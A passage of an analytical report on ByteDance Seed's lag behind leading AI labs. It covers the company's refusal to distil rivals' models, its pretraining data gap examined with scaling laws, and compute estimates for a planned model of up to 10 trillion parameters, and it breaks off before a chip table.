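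Other signs suggest that Seed is behind the best Chinese labs. It had still not replaced Seed2.1 by mid-November, when 钛媒体 reported that Doubao's office product had added Kimi 3.1 Pro. Many companies offer rivals' models alongside their own, so the addition doesn't necessarily mean ByteDance considers its own model worse. But together with Liang's remarks, these signs make a lag of more than five months likely. A year is a reasonable working guess for Seed's lag, though no one has measured it.

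### The moving target

How fast Seed has to improve depends on whether it is aiming for the November 2026 frontier or the 2029 frontier. Extrapolation gives a rough estimate of the gap between them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

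The 26 months between November 2026 and January 2029 allow about seven doublings, which would multiply the 27-hour horizon by 128, to roughly 3,500 hours, or about a year and three-quarters of full-time work. At the same pace, the horizon ByteDance has to match would be about ten times longer in January 2030 than in January 2029.

The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Trends this steep often slow, METR already finds the newest models hard to measure, and a time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure everything a model can do. But at almost any plausible pace, the best models of 2029 would be far more capable than today's.

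If Seed is 12 months behind, it must make 12 months' worth of frontier progress in 26 months to reach the *November 2026* frontier by January 2029. It could do that at less than half the leaders' speed. All three views are compatible with Seed meeting that date. Even if Zhang Chi is right that the gap is widening, Seed could reach today's level a year early.

To reach the January 2029 frontier, Seed would have to make up those 12 months and also the 26 months of progress that the leading labs will have added by then. That means making 38 months of progress in 26, or moving at about one and a half times the leading labs' speed for more than two years. If the deadline is the end of 2030, the required speed falls to about one and a quarter times theirs. The view of ByteDance's leaders depends on Seed moving roughly this fast, which won't happen if Zhang Chi is right about the feedback loop.

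The midpoint of the British institute's estimated range for the gap fell from eight months to five and a half in around a year, which suggests that the best Chinese labs have been gaining roughly two and a half months a year. At that rate, a lab five months behind would catch up around the end of 2028, and a lab 12 months behind not until about 2031. The optimists' evidence therefore makes 2029 look about right for Moonshot and somewhat early for ByteDance, which would first have to stop falling further behind.

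## Whether refusing distillation helps or delays ByteDance

ByteDance's refusal to train on competitors' outputs may partly explain why Seed trails Moonshot and Alibaba as well as the American labs. Zhang Yiming and Zhu Wenjia defend the refusal as necessary for eventually reaching the frontier. Some Seed researchers have argued more than once that the policy holds the company back.

### How a rival's model becomes training data

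A developer starts with tasks that its own model handles badly, such as hard programming problems. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the replies. It then runs the code, checks the calculations and discards the replies that fail. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the rest. Fine-tuning works like pretraining, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's replies, so its own most likely output gradually comes to resemble them.

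A distillation dataset can be small. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. Reuters reported the case in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), which is based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

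What the student learns depends on what the teacher's replies contain. Final answers teach it facts and a style of answering. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, also show it how to break a problem into steps. Records of an agent at work show it which tool to use and how to recover from a mistake. None of these replies include the teacher's pretraining data or design, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

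Scores rise quickly because the student no longer has to find good solutions by itself. Suppose it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Under reinforcement learning, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce one success, and the reward is a single number for the whole attempt. A good teacher may solve the problem on the first try, and the student then learns from every token of the solution. Human experts can write solutions too, but they take longer and cost more, as Zhang Chi pointed out in the Into Asia interview.

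### Zhang's instruction of July 2026

The Information reported Zhang's instruction on 5 August 2026, citing two ByteDance employees. According to a summary on the Chinese site DoNews, Zhang seldom spoke at Seed's meetings but did at this one, after other leaders had explained why ByteDance would not use distillation to get ahead. He said the company should be willing to give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, but did not say what those goals were.

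A fuller version appeared the next day in The Paper and in 罗 (2026), *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, both citing ByteDance insiders. In it, Zhang called for long-term thinking and delayed gratification instead of using other people's outputs to gain a temporary place in the rankings. The two outlets give that sentence in identical Chinese, so someone at ByteDance probably gave reporters an agreed text. The wording is therefore better evidence of the position ByteDance wanted to make public than of exactly what Zhang said.

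The instruction ended a long argument inside Seed. Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises an account by the journalist Luo Yihang, who cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Luo counted at least three major debates:

- After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some researchers proposed adding answers from closed American models to Seed's training data, as a supplement to its own work. Management refused.
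- Around the end of 2025, American labs were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which ByteDance could not buy. Researchers argued that better data could make up for weaker chips. The idea gained support, but management again withheld approval.
- After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, researchers suggested a compromise, to distil only open-weight models. ByteDance could run those on its own servers, with no need to break an American company's rules on access. Zhang rejected this too.

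The compromise would have removed much of the legal and political risk. If Luo's account is right, Zhang's rejection of it is the best evidence that he objects to distillation itself.

### The rivals that American agencies accuse of distilling

In August, *赌注十万亿* (高, 2026), an article on the technology site Leiphone, reported the current ranking from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 was second in the world, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 seventh and DeepSeek V4 Flash eighth, while ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro was 21st. ByteDance employees told The Information that people inside the company saw the refusal to distil as one reason for the lag.

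A month later, American security agencies accused all four of those rivals of distilling American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's international name. The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and claims that they had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, partly through proxy services that hid who was sending the requests.

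ByteDance was not among the six firms. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms and lists the US* (Stan, 2026) gives the same list. Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers had not included ByteDance either, according to Pekingnology. American agencies would be unlikely to overlook the owner of TikTok, so the omission is fairly good evidence that Seed was not distilling on a large scale through American companies' services, though it doesn't prove that Seed never distilled.

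Distillation is not illegal, and it is common outside China too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is mostly about their terms of use and how the Chinese companies got access. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. The officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. According to DW, China's commerce ministry has dismissed American accusations of this kind as lacking a factual basis and called them "AI hegemonism".

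It is much clearer that the rivals used distillation than how much of their success comes from it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some of the advisory's dates can't be right, which is a reason for caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after that period and months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

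The agencies also accuse Moonshot of taking a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Pretraining a large model typically takes months, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, the Fable data can only have gone into the last stages of K3's training. That data could still have raised K3's scores noticeably, but it can't explain how Moonshot built a 2.8-trillion-parameter pretrained model.

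Seed's low rank may instead be due to its model's size. K3 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 Max are both very large, and Zhu has said that Seed's next model must be significantly bigger than its current one. The agencies also accuse MiniMax and StepFun of distillation, but neither company made any of the four Chinese models that 高 lists in the top ten. Distillation is evidently not enough to reach the top ten, though it may well have helped the companies that did.

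### Zhu Wenjia's argument

In the scholarship speech of 3 December, Zhu conceded the main point in favour of distillation, that it is the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within a few months, but objected to its later effects.

**Reasoning traces will become less useful.** Zhu expects models to do more of their thinking in latent space (the numbers that pass between their layers) instead of writing it out. The traces that rivals can still collect may also be strange and hard to learn from.

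ByteDance has built models of this kind itself, which makes the prediction more credible. The speech, as 王 reproduced it, describes Ouro, a set of four small models published in 2025 that use the same layers several times, and Recycler, a design that reuses a token's internal state so that less information is lost when the model reasons in words. The additional thinking in these designs leaves no text for a competitor to copy. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra uses an architecture similar to Ouro's. If those reports are right, one of the best teachers already does part of its reasoning without writing it out.

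American labs can also deliberately spoil the data by subtly altering their replies to suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends. A model trained on such replies would learn less, and its developers might not realize why.

Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, customers can still see the final answers, code and agent actions they are paying for. The agencies also say MiniMax was distilling written reasoning as recently as late 2025. Zhu is probably right that traces will lose value, but a decline by 2028 could equally be a reason to use them now.

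**Distilled data hides whether pretraining has improved.** Zhu gives the example of a developer that adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training. The model quickly gets much better, but the team can no longer tell how good its pretraining was.

As an invented example, suppose Seed improves its pretraining, and the new model scores 46 on a test after ordinary post-training, up from 40 for the old one. If Seed then trains both on the same teacher's solutions, the new model might score 71 and the old one 70, because both have learned the same skills from the teacher. A one-point difference could easily be chance, so the real improvement in pretraining would look like a failure.

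Distillation makes this feedback harder to get, but Seed can still get it in two ways. It can compare pretraining loss before post-training starts, a measure Zhu cited in the same speech, though loss is only a rough guide to how well a model will work as an agent. It can also post-train a second copy of each model without the distilled data, though this uses scarce computing capacity.

The amount of data also matters. The American agencies refer to billions of tokens, while Zhu's example involves trillions. A company could more easily reach trillions with an open-weight model running on its own servers. Zhu's argument is therefore strongest against the compromise that Zhang rejected in July, and weaker against using a few thousand carefully chosen solutions.

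**A team must be able to explain its gains to learn to innovate.** Zhu argued that a team that receives finished data doesn't learn how to make it, and so misses the experience that later inventions depend on. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned in their own distillation paper that relying on the method too much could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the breakthroughs of more advanced companies.

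This is too strong as a general rule, and the speech contains a counterexample. Zhu mentioned that DeepSeek had developed ByteDance's Hyper-Connections further and used the result in its V4 model. DeepSeek is also the company whose distillation the American agencies describe in most detail. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek was distilling and innovating at the same time.

A milder version of the argument is more convincing. A team has limited time, and relying on distillation can leave less of it for the harder work of producing its own data. Zhang Chi thought American labs had better data because they had built their own systems for producing it, while "we sort of spent too much time on distillation". This is one researcher's impression, but Zhang Chi had little reason to defend ByteDance's policy.

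高's first objection is model collapse, a popular argument that Zhu did not use. It rests on a 2024 study in *Nature*, which found that models trained repeatedly on model-written data lose the rare parts of the original distribution. This risk applies to synthetic data in general, including data from Seed's own models, so it isn't a good reason to avoid a rival's outputs in particular. Developers can also reduce it by filtering the data and mixing in human writing.

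### How complete the refusal is

Pekingnology reports that in 2023 some ByteDance engineers used data from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model. That April, ByteDance introduced checks on access to GPT, and then told its model team to keep GPT-generated material out of the training data. It later sampled its models' outputs and tested how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who had quietly used GPT for their work.

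The early use may have gone further than that account suggests. In December 2023 The Verge reported, citing internal documents, that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's service in nearly every phase of developing its first large model, including training. ByteDance replied that it had removed GPT-generated data from its training set around the middle of that year. OpenAI suspended the company's account while it investigated. 高 also cites an unnamed executive at a large Chinese technology company, who said that ByteDance distilled at first and that Zhang later changed course.

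There is less evidence for the years after 2023. The rule from that year covered GPT, and Seed wrote an explicit ban on distilling open-weight models only after the July 2026 meeting. So for about three years, a researcher could have trained on an open Chinese model without clearly breaking a written rule. Zhang Chi's "we" might refer to Seed in that period, but it could equally mean Chinese labs in general. Nobody has shown that a released Seed model from those years was trained on distilled data.

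ByteDance's current policy still allows self-distillation, in which a large Seed model teaches a smaller one. TechNode also pointed out in August that the report of Zhang's remarks did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. "Not rely on" is therefore best read as a ban on using competitors' models as teachers.

Even that is difficult to enforce. ByteDance uses technical checks on access to outside models, but a researcher can run a downloaded open-weight model on a company machine without contacting an outside service. Web text also contains a lot of writing by ChatGPT and other models, which no company can remove completely.

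Rivals' models can also help Seed in other ways. Zhang Chi said ByteDance's international divisions could use Cursor, a programming tool that gives access to Claude. 陈 and 阳 report that the company also pays half of what employees spend on outside AI products. If Claude writes part of a training program, Seed benefits from a rival's model without distilling it.

### Other possible motives

The Information's sources said one reason for the policy was ByteDance's troubled history with the American government over TikTok, but Luo's sources said TikTok had "almost zero" weight in the decision. Liang Rubo also denied outside pressure in August, calling the theory pure guesswork, according to 银杏科技 (2026), in *这一次，张一鸣为何亲自发声？*.

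Luo treats the 2023 rule as evidence against a political motive, because distillation was not yet a political issue. But TikTok already was one, and its chief executive testified before a hostile committee of the US Congress in March 2023, a month before ByteDance introduced its checks on GPT. Someone at the company had probably thought about the risk of an American accusation. This inferred motive explains the ban on American models much better than the ban on Chinese open-weight ones.

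Commercial motives are also plausible, though no source states them. According to DoNews, ByteDance is the only major Chinese AI company whose language models are almost all proprietary. Customers have little reason to pay for a closed model that mostly reproduces what they can download free from Moonshot. The policy also gives ByteDance a flattering explanation for ranking 21st, which is that it declined to take a shortcut.

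### The effect on the 2029–2030 date

Distillation could probably bring Seed closer to the frontier in the next year. Seed trails by roughly a year and Moonshot's K3 by about five months, so the gain would be at most about seven months. It is likely to be well below that, because Moonshot's lead over Seed also comes from size and engineering.

Even gaining the full seven months would leave Seed with most of the work still to do. To match the frontier of January 2029, it would need to progress at about 1.2 times the leaders' speed, down from about 1.5 times. Distillation gives Seed a better starting point, but it can't supply the extra speed for long, because a teacher model has to exist before a student model can learn from it. A student can surpass its teacher through further reinforcement learning, but that depends on the research ability Zhu wants Seed to build.

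The refusal therefore probably delays ByteDance by a few months, and it makes parity more likely only if Seed uses the time to learn something that a distilling rival would not. Zhu admitted that the choice is risky and, according to 邓 and 张, warned that ByteDance could end up in a very weak position or suffer serious consequences if in-house development leaves it behind.

As a compromise, Seed could have used distillation for the models in its products while keeping a separate research line free of rivals' data. This would have addressed most of Zhu's objection about feedback but required more computing power. None of the accounts of the three debates mentions anyone proposing it.

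## How much less data Seed has, and how much that matters

According to IT之家's version of the Bloomberg story, Zhang Yiming told staff that Seed's pretraining dataset is several orders of magnitude smaller than those of its top American rivals. Three weeks later, Zhu Wenjia publicly gave figures that imply a much smaller gap.

### The likely ratio

In the scholarship speech, whose text 王 reproduced, Zhu put the frontier labs' pretraining data at close to 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use, and said at least half of it may be synthetic. Zhu called this industry conjecture, so it is a competitor's informed guess.

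ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) reports that Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion parameters, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. 200 trillion tokens is about 17 times as many.

The real ratio is probably lower. In its model card for a variant of the same model, *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), ByteDance boasts of good results "with only 12T tokens", which suggests that it already considered 12 trillion a small number in August 2025. The comparison is also between the data for a small 2025 model and the labs' data in late 2026, and Seed's larger closed models have probably been trained on more text since then.

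"Several orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold gap. If the labs have 200 trillion tokens, Seed would have at most 2 trillion, which is hardly believable because ByteDance trained a small free model on six times that more than a year ago. The phrase could be accurate for something narrower, such as records of agents doing difficult work, or Zhang may have used it loosely to mean "far smaller". For pretraining data as a whole, the evidence supports the labs having three to 17 times as much as Seed, or about one order of magnitude more at most.

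### What a larger dataset buys

The best-known way to estimate the value of more data is a formula from 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this curve to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss per token.
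- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α determine how much loss a limited model size adds, and how fast that part shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for limited data.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 2 trillion tokens, the data term is 410.7 divided by about 2,780 (2 trillion to the power 0.28), which is 0.148.

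At the time, developers mostly made models bigger without giving them more text. Hoffmann's team tested their theory by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as the earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher.

The constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of dots in one of the original graphs and refitted the curve. Hoffmann's team then confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β to two digits had added to the error. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The old ones still appear, for example in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

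The table gives the data term for 2 trillion tokens (what a hundredfold gap would imply), 12 trillion (Seed-OSS's figure) and 200 trillion (the labs' supposed figure).

| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 constants | Data term, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 0.148 | 0.066 |
| 12 trillion | 0.089 | 0.034 |
| 200 trillion | 0.041 | 0.012 |

On the corrected figures, increasing the training data from 12 trillion to 200 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.022. The loss is a natural logarithm, so the model would give the right token about 2% more probability on average. That is a minor gain for a small model. The limited size of a model with 36 billion parameters adds 0.103 to its loss, so the extra data would remove only 16% of its avoidable loss (the part above E).

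ByteDance may now be training a model with 10 trillion parameters. If that model used all of them for every token, its limited size would add only 0.015 to its loss, and the same extra data would remove 45% of the avoidable loss. Seed's data gap therefore did little harm at the size of Seed-OSS, but could cancel much of the benefit of a far larger model. Zhu likewise told the audience that training a large model only makes sense with a big increase in high-quality data.

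These percentages are rough because 200 trillion tokens is 400 times the largest amount in the 2022 experiments. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that small models on extremely long training runs keep learning, but more slowly than such formulas predict, so even 16% is probably too high for the smaller model. The formula also treats all tokens as equally good, and a lower loss doesn't reliably mean better work as an agent.

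### How many tokens a 10-trillion-parameter model needs

A popular rule of thumb from the same research is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. The compute needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (N × D), so with a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The best split between the two is the one that gives the lowest loss.

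The best ratio of tokens to parameters changes little as compute budgets grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio is proportional to the budget raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero because α and β are almost equal. With the corrected constants, a budget 100 times larger lowers the best ratio by 11%.

Twenty tokens for each of 10 trillion parameters comes to 200 trillion tokens. Seed-OSS's 12 trillion would suit a model of 600 billion parameters.

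This agreement may not support Zhu's figure, because the industry conjecture may itself come from the rule. 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion parameters. Multiplying that by 20 gives 160 trillion tokens, which someone might well call "nearly 200".

The rule also gives the lowest loss only for a fixed *training* budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Companies with many users often prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run. ByteDance trained Seed-OSS on 333 tokens per parameter. However, Besiroglu and colleagues mention research by Bi and others (2024) in which higher-quality data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

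The formula is also harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models, because it describes dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Suppose a 10-trillion-parameter model uses 500 billion parameters for each token. The rule gives 200 trillion tokens if all the parameters count, but only 10 trillion, less than Seed-OSS had, if just the active ones do. The right number is probably in between, since the inactive parameters still have to learn something from the text that does reach them. So a 10-trillion-parameter Seed model would very likely need more than 12 trillion tokens, but the rule doesn't establish that it needs 200 trillion.

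### Making synthetic data, and paying for it

Few companies could collect 200 trillion good tokens of human writing. 超聚焦's *10万亿参数大模型还没影，字节先造了个一级部门* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, adjusted for quality and repeated use. If training datasets kept growing at their past rate, developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. If half of the labs' data is human writing, they already use the equivalent of a third of that stock, and the other half of their data has to come from models.

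Seed's researchers have published a method for making such data. Hao, Shen and Li (2025), in *MAGA*, turned 195 billion tokens of educational web text into 770 billion by rewriting each document for different readers:

1. A large model takes a sample of documents and picks five combinations of genre and audience for each. A beginner's first-aid guide might become one text for medical students and another for office workers.
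2. The model writes the new versions, then scores such rewrites from 1 to 5. A version may change the style or leave things out, but it loses points if nobody could tell which document it came from.
3. The researchers filter these examples and use them to train much smaller models, which rewrite the whole collection cheaply.
4. A cleaning step strips out stock phrases such as "Please note that" and drops documents that share too few keywords with their source.

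Hao and colleagues compared adding this rewritten text with repeating the best original text. In their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, rewriting raised the average test score by 3.7 points, while repetition raised it by 1.4. The advantage was much smaller in their smallest model, which is encouraging for a company planning a much larger one, though 13 billion parameters is far from 10 trillion.

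The rewritten text also made the models worse at predicting ordinary held-out text, even as their test scores rose. This is a problem for the scaling law, which measures only loss and so can't be used to estimate how much of a 200-trillion-token dataset's value would remain if half of it were synthetic.

Models learn different things from different kinds of synthetic data. ByteDance released Seed-OSS in two versions, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. On the mathematics test MATH, the version with synthetic data scored 81.7 and the version without it scored 61.3. But on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, the synthetic data lowered the score from 7.4 to 5.8. More practice problems would therefore do little to fix Seed 2.0's weakness in long-tail knowledge.

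Good reasoning data is expensive to produce because most of what a model writes is useless for training. A developer might have its model attempt a problem many times, check the answers, and discard the wrong, repetitive or trivial solutions. Zhu estimated that obtaining 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion and discarding 90% of them.

At Zhu's rate of ten attempts per usable token, generating half of a 200-trillion-token dataset takes about 1.7 times as much computing power as the whole pretraining run, if the generating model has as many active parameters as the one being trained. A model uses roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to generate a token and about six to train on one. Each usable token therefore takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and another six to train on. In practice, generation could take even more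 computing power, because chips work less efficiently when a model generates one token at a time.

A smaller generator needs much less computing. One with a tenth of the active parameters would use only about a sixth as much as the training run. A small model can rewrite web pages, and Hao and colleagues used one with 3.3 billion parameters. But solving hard problems usually takes a strong model, and ByteDance won't use a competitor's.

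ByteDance has a great deal of computing power for running models. In June its models were handling 180 trillion tokens a day for users, but much of that was text the models read, which takes less computing power than text they write. If they write a tenth of the total, producing 1,000 trillion tokens would occupy the entire service for eight weeks. ByteDance can't switch off Doubao for that long, so in practice it needs extra chips to make up for Seed's shortage of data.

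### Why Seed has less

A shortage of Chinese text is probably not a major reason Seed has less data. Seed-OSS's model card describes the model as mainly for international use, and the web text behind the rewriting experiment was English. A company in Beijing can collect public English pages much as one in San Francisco can. Seed also hasn't run out of public text, since 12 trillion tokens is only 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of the supply.

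Filtering explains more. Web crawls contain hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to Hao and colleagues, but strict quality filters remove about 90% of them. A developer that starts with 150 trillion tokens and filters this strictly is left with about 15 trillion. Seed could quickly enlarge its dataset by loosening its filters, but that wouldn't necessarily improve its model. Token count alone is therefore a poor measure of how far behind Seed's data is.

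American companies have also paid for text that crawlers can't reach. 超聚焦 reports that Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and that OpenAI licensed News Corp's newspapers. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning millions of printed books. It had earlier downloaded millions of pirated books, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement that a federal court approved in July 2026.

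ByteDance could afford deals like these, and they add relatively few tokens. If an average book has 130,000 tokens, five million books contain 0.65 trillion, or about 0.3% of the labs' supposed total. Books may be worth far more per token than web pages, so licensing could matter for quality, but it can't explain a gap of 100 trillion tokens or more.

A lack of feedback from demanding users is the cause that best fits the testimony from inside ByteDance. Zhu said the frontier labs have more high-value data from usage, better know-how in synthetic data and more investment. In the Into Asia interview, Zhang Chi also blamed weak feedback.

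*中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (Z Finance, 2026) reports that ByteDance's own teams didn't want to use Seed's early coding model, and that even the company's programming tool, TRAE, first connected to DeepSeek and Claude Code instead. Seed therefore missed out on the records it most needed, those of programmers giving vague instructions, rejecting bad code and correcting mistakes. In 2026 ByteDance ordered internal teams to use Seed and set aside more than $10 million to buy programming data. Z Finance doesn't name its sources for this, but the order strongly suggests that staff didn't like the coding model.

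Cheap labour doesn't seem to have made up for this. Zhang Chi had expected lower wages to give Chinese companies more data, but American companies hire people around the world to label theirs.

### Why Douyin and TikTok haven't solved the problem

ByteDance owns one of the largest video collections in the world, but very little of it resembles the text a language model needs. A one-minute clip of continuous speech yields about 200 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take five billion such clips. Many of them would repeat the same jokes, songs and sales pitches. 田 made the general point in November that no amount of short video will produce complex reasoning by itself, and that ByteDance still has to license, clean and restructure its data.

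The missing material is mostly records of people working step by step, such as finding a bug or revising a contract. Short videos rarely show this. A dance clip can help Seedance learn how bodies move, but it contains no reasoning for a language model to learn from.

Even for video models, more data isn't always better. According to Z Finance, ByteDance found that training on too many low-quality short videos led its video model to learn only the key frames. The company now removes such clips and buys high-frame-rate master copies from the film industry. If that is right, Bloomberg's explanation of Seedance's success, the size of ByteDance's video stock, is only partly correct, because careful selection also contributed a lot. Seedance has at least 1,000 data and evaluation staff.

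Video may become more useful as Seed merges its models. A new Seed unit called Pretrain Data manages text, code, image and speech data together, partly for models that handle all of them at once. Such a model could learn from video how objects behave, but it would still need other data to learn programming.

### What ByteDance can do about it

In August 2026, ByteDance merged several teams that had been buying data separately into one department on the same level as Seed. Another unit, Pretrain Data, decides what goes into Seed's models. Li Chenggang heads Pretrain Data and Shen Ke runs its text branch, according to Z Finance. Their names match those of two of the three researchers behind the rewriting method, so Seed is probably using some version of it on a larger scale.

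Buying work from experts can improve the quality of training data but can't add much volume. Z Finance reports that ByteDance pays overseas specialists $50 to $250 an hour. At $100 an hour, $10 million buys 100,000 hours. If each hour yields 2,000 tokens, the total is 200 million tokens, one millionth of 200 trillion. Such data is valuable mainly as examples for generating synthetic data, or in post-training, where small amounts have more effect.

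Feedback may improve as ByteDance brings its business products closer to Seed. Zhang told Seed staff in the summer that pooling the resources of Volcano Engine, Doubao and the office software Feishu was meant to create an advantage in computing power and data, according to a LatePost report relayed by 智东西. Office software at least involves long, practical tasks, which Doubao's two-minute visits lack.

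The easiest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. According to Hao and colleagues, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) showed that models can go through the same text up to four times with almost no loss compared with fresh text. Four passes over 12 trillion tokens would therefore be worth nearly 48 trillion fresh tokens, which would cut the 17-fold gap to about fourfold. Rewriting the text once at the rate Hao and colleagues achieved would yield about as much, with more variety. The frontier labs can use both methods too, so these gains would help Seed train a larger model but might not bring it closer to its rivals.

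ByteDance could plausibly reach 200 trillion tokens well before 2029 if it had the computing power to generate them. Good feedback will be harder to get while programmers and researchers can choose better models.

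## Computing power, money and staff

ByteDance is relying on one very large model for much of its recovery in language models. To match the frontier labs in 2029, it would have to train that model and then several successors while also running Doubao and Seedance.

### The model with up to 10 trillion parameters

The Financial Times reported on 7 August 2026, citing three people, that ByteDance was in the early stages of pretraining a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary, *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), adds an industry guess of about 5 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with an estimated 8 trillion or so for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't publish these sizes. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

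The evening before, LatePost's *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026) had reported that ByteDance was still only discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Xiang Liang, who runs the Seed Foundation team, would lead it with Shen Ke, who is in charge of text data for pretraining. Seed 2.0 had made little impression on the market in February, and many Seed teams spent the following months asking what had gone wrong. One idea was to stop chasing rivals at the current model size and go straight to a model several times larger than theirs. A person close to Seed told LatePost that this was "like a gamble".

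Training a very large model is a gamble because developers learn most of what they need to know too late. They can test a design on small models and extrapolate, but some problems appear only at full size, after thousands of chips have been running for weeks. If there turns out to be too little data for a model that large, ByteDance will have used its best computing capacity for months to train a model that is expensive to run and not much smarter.

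The two reports probably describe the same project. The Financial Times' sources said that ByteDance would settle the model's exact size later. Engineers normally choose the number of parameters before full training starts, so the "early stage" may have consisted of smaller test runs. In that case, the usual three to six months of pretraining had not yet begun in August.

ByteDance had not announced the model by early December. If full pretraining did begin in August, it should finish between November and February, and ByteDance would release the model in the first half of 2027, after post-training. ByteDance would then have a model roughly the size of Mythos 5 up to a year after Anthropic, and Seed already seems to be about that far behind.

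Doubao 2.2, a smaller model, is late too. 字母AI, a commentary account on 钛媒体, wrote on 7 December that it had been due in August, although Seed had upgraded 2.1 Pro in September. The big model may have taken chips and people away from 2.2, but it's equally possible that 2.2 wasn't good enough to release.

### How much computing it needs

The usual estimate for a pretraining run is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of *active* parameters (those the model uses for each token) and D the number of training tokens. ByteDance has published neither N nor D for this model, so both have to be assumed:

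- **Active parameters: 500 billion**, or one in twenty of the 10 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 used about 5.5% of its parameters for each token and Moonshot's Kimi K2 about 3%.
- **Training tokens: 50 trillion or 200 trillion.** The lower number is about four passes over a dataset the size of Seed-OSS's, and the higher one is what Zhu Wenjia thinks the frontier labs use.

With 50 trillion tokens the run takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and with 200 trillion it takes 6 × 10^26. If the active share were 3% or 10% instead of 5%, the range would widen to between 0.9 × 10^26 and 12 × 10^26. These are rough numbers, but even the lowest is about 35 times what Seed-OSS needed.

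The next table converts the two main estimates into chips. It assumes pretraining lasts 120 days and the chips do useful work at 40% of their peak speed, using 16-bit arithmetic. The Nvidia speeds come from the company's specifications. The Ascend speed comes from a DeepSeek result of 425 trillion operations a second, about 98.5% of the chip's peak, which Yicai reported on 6 December.

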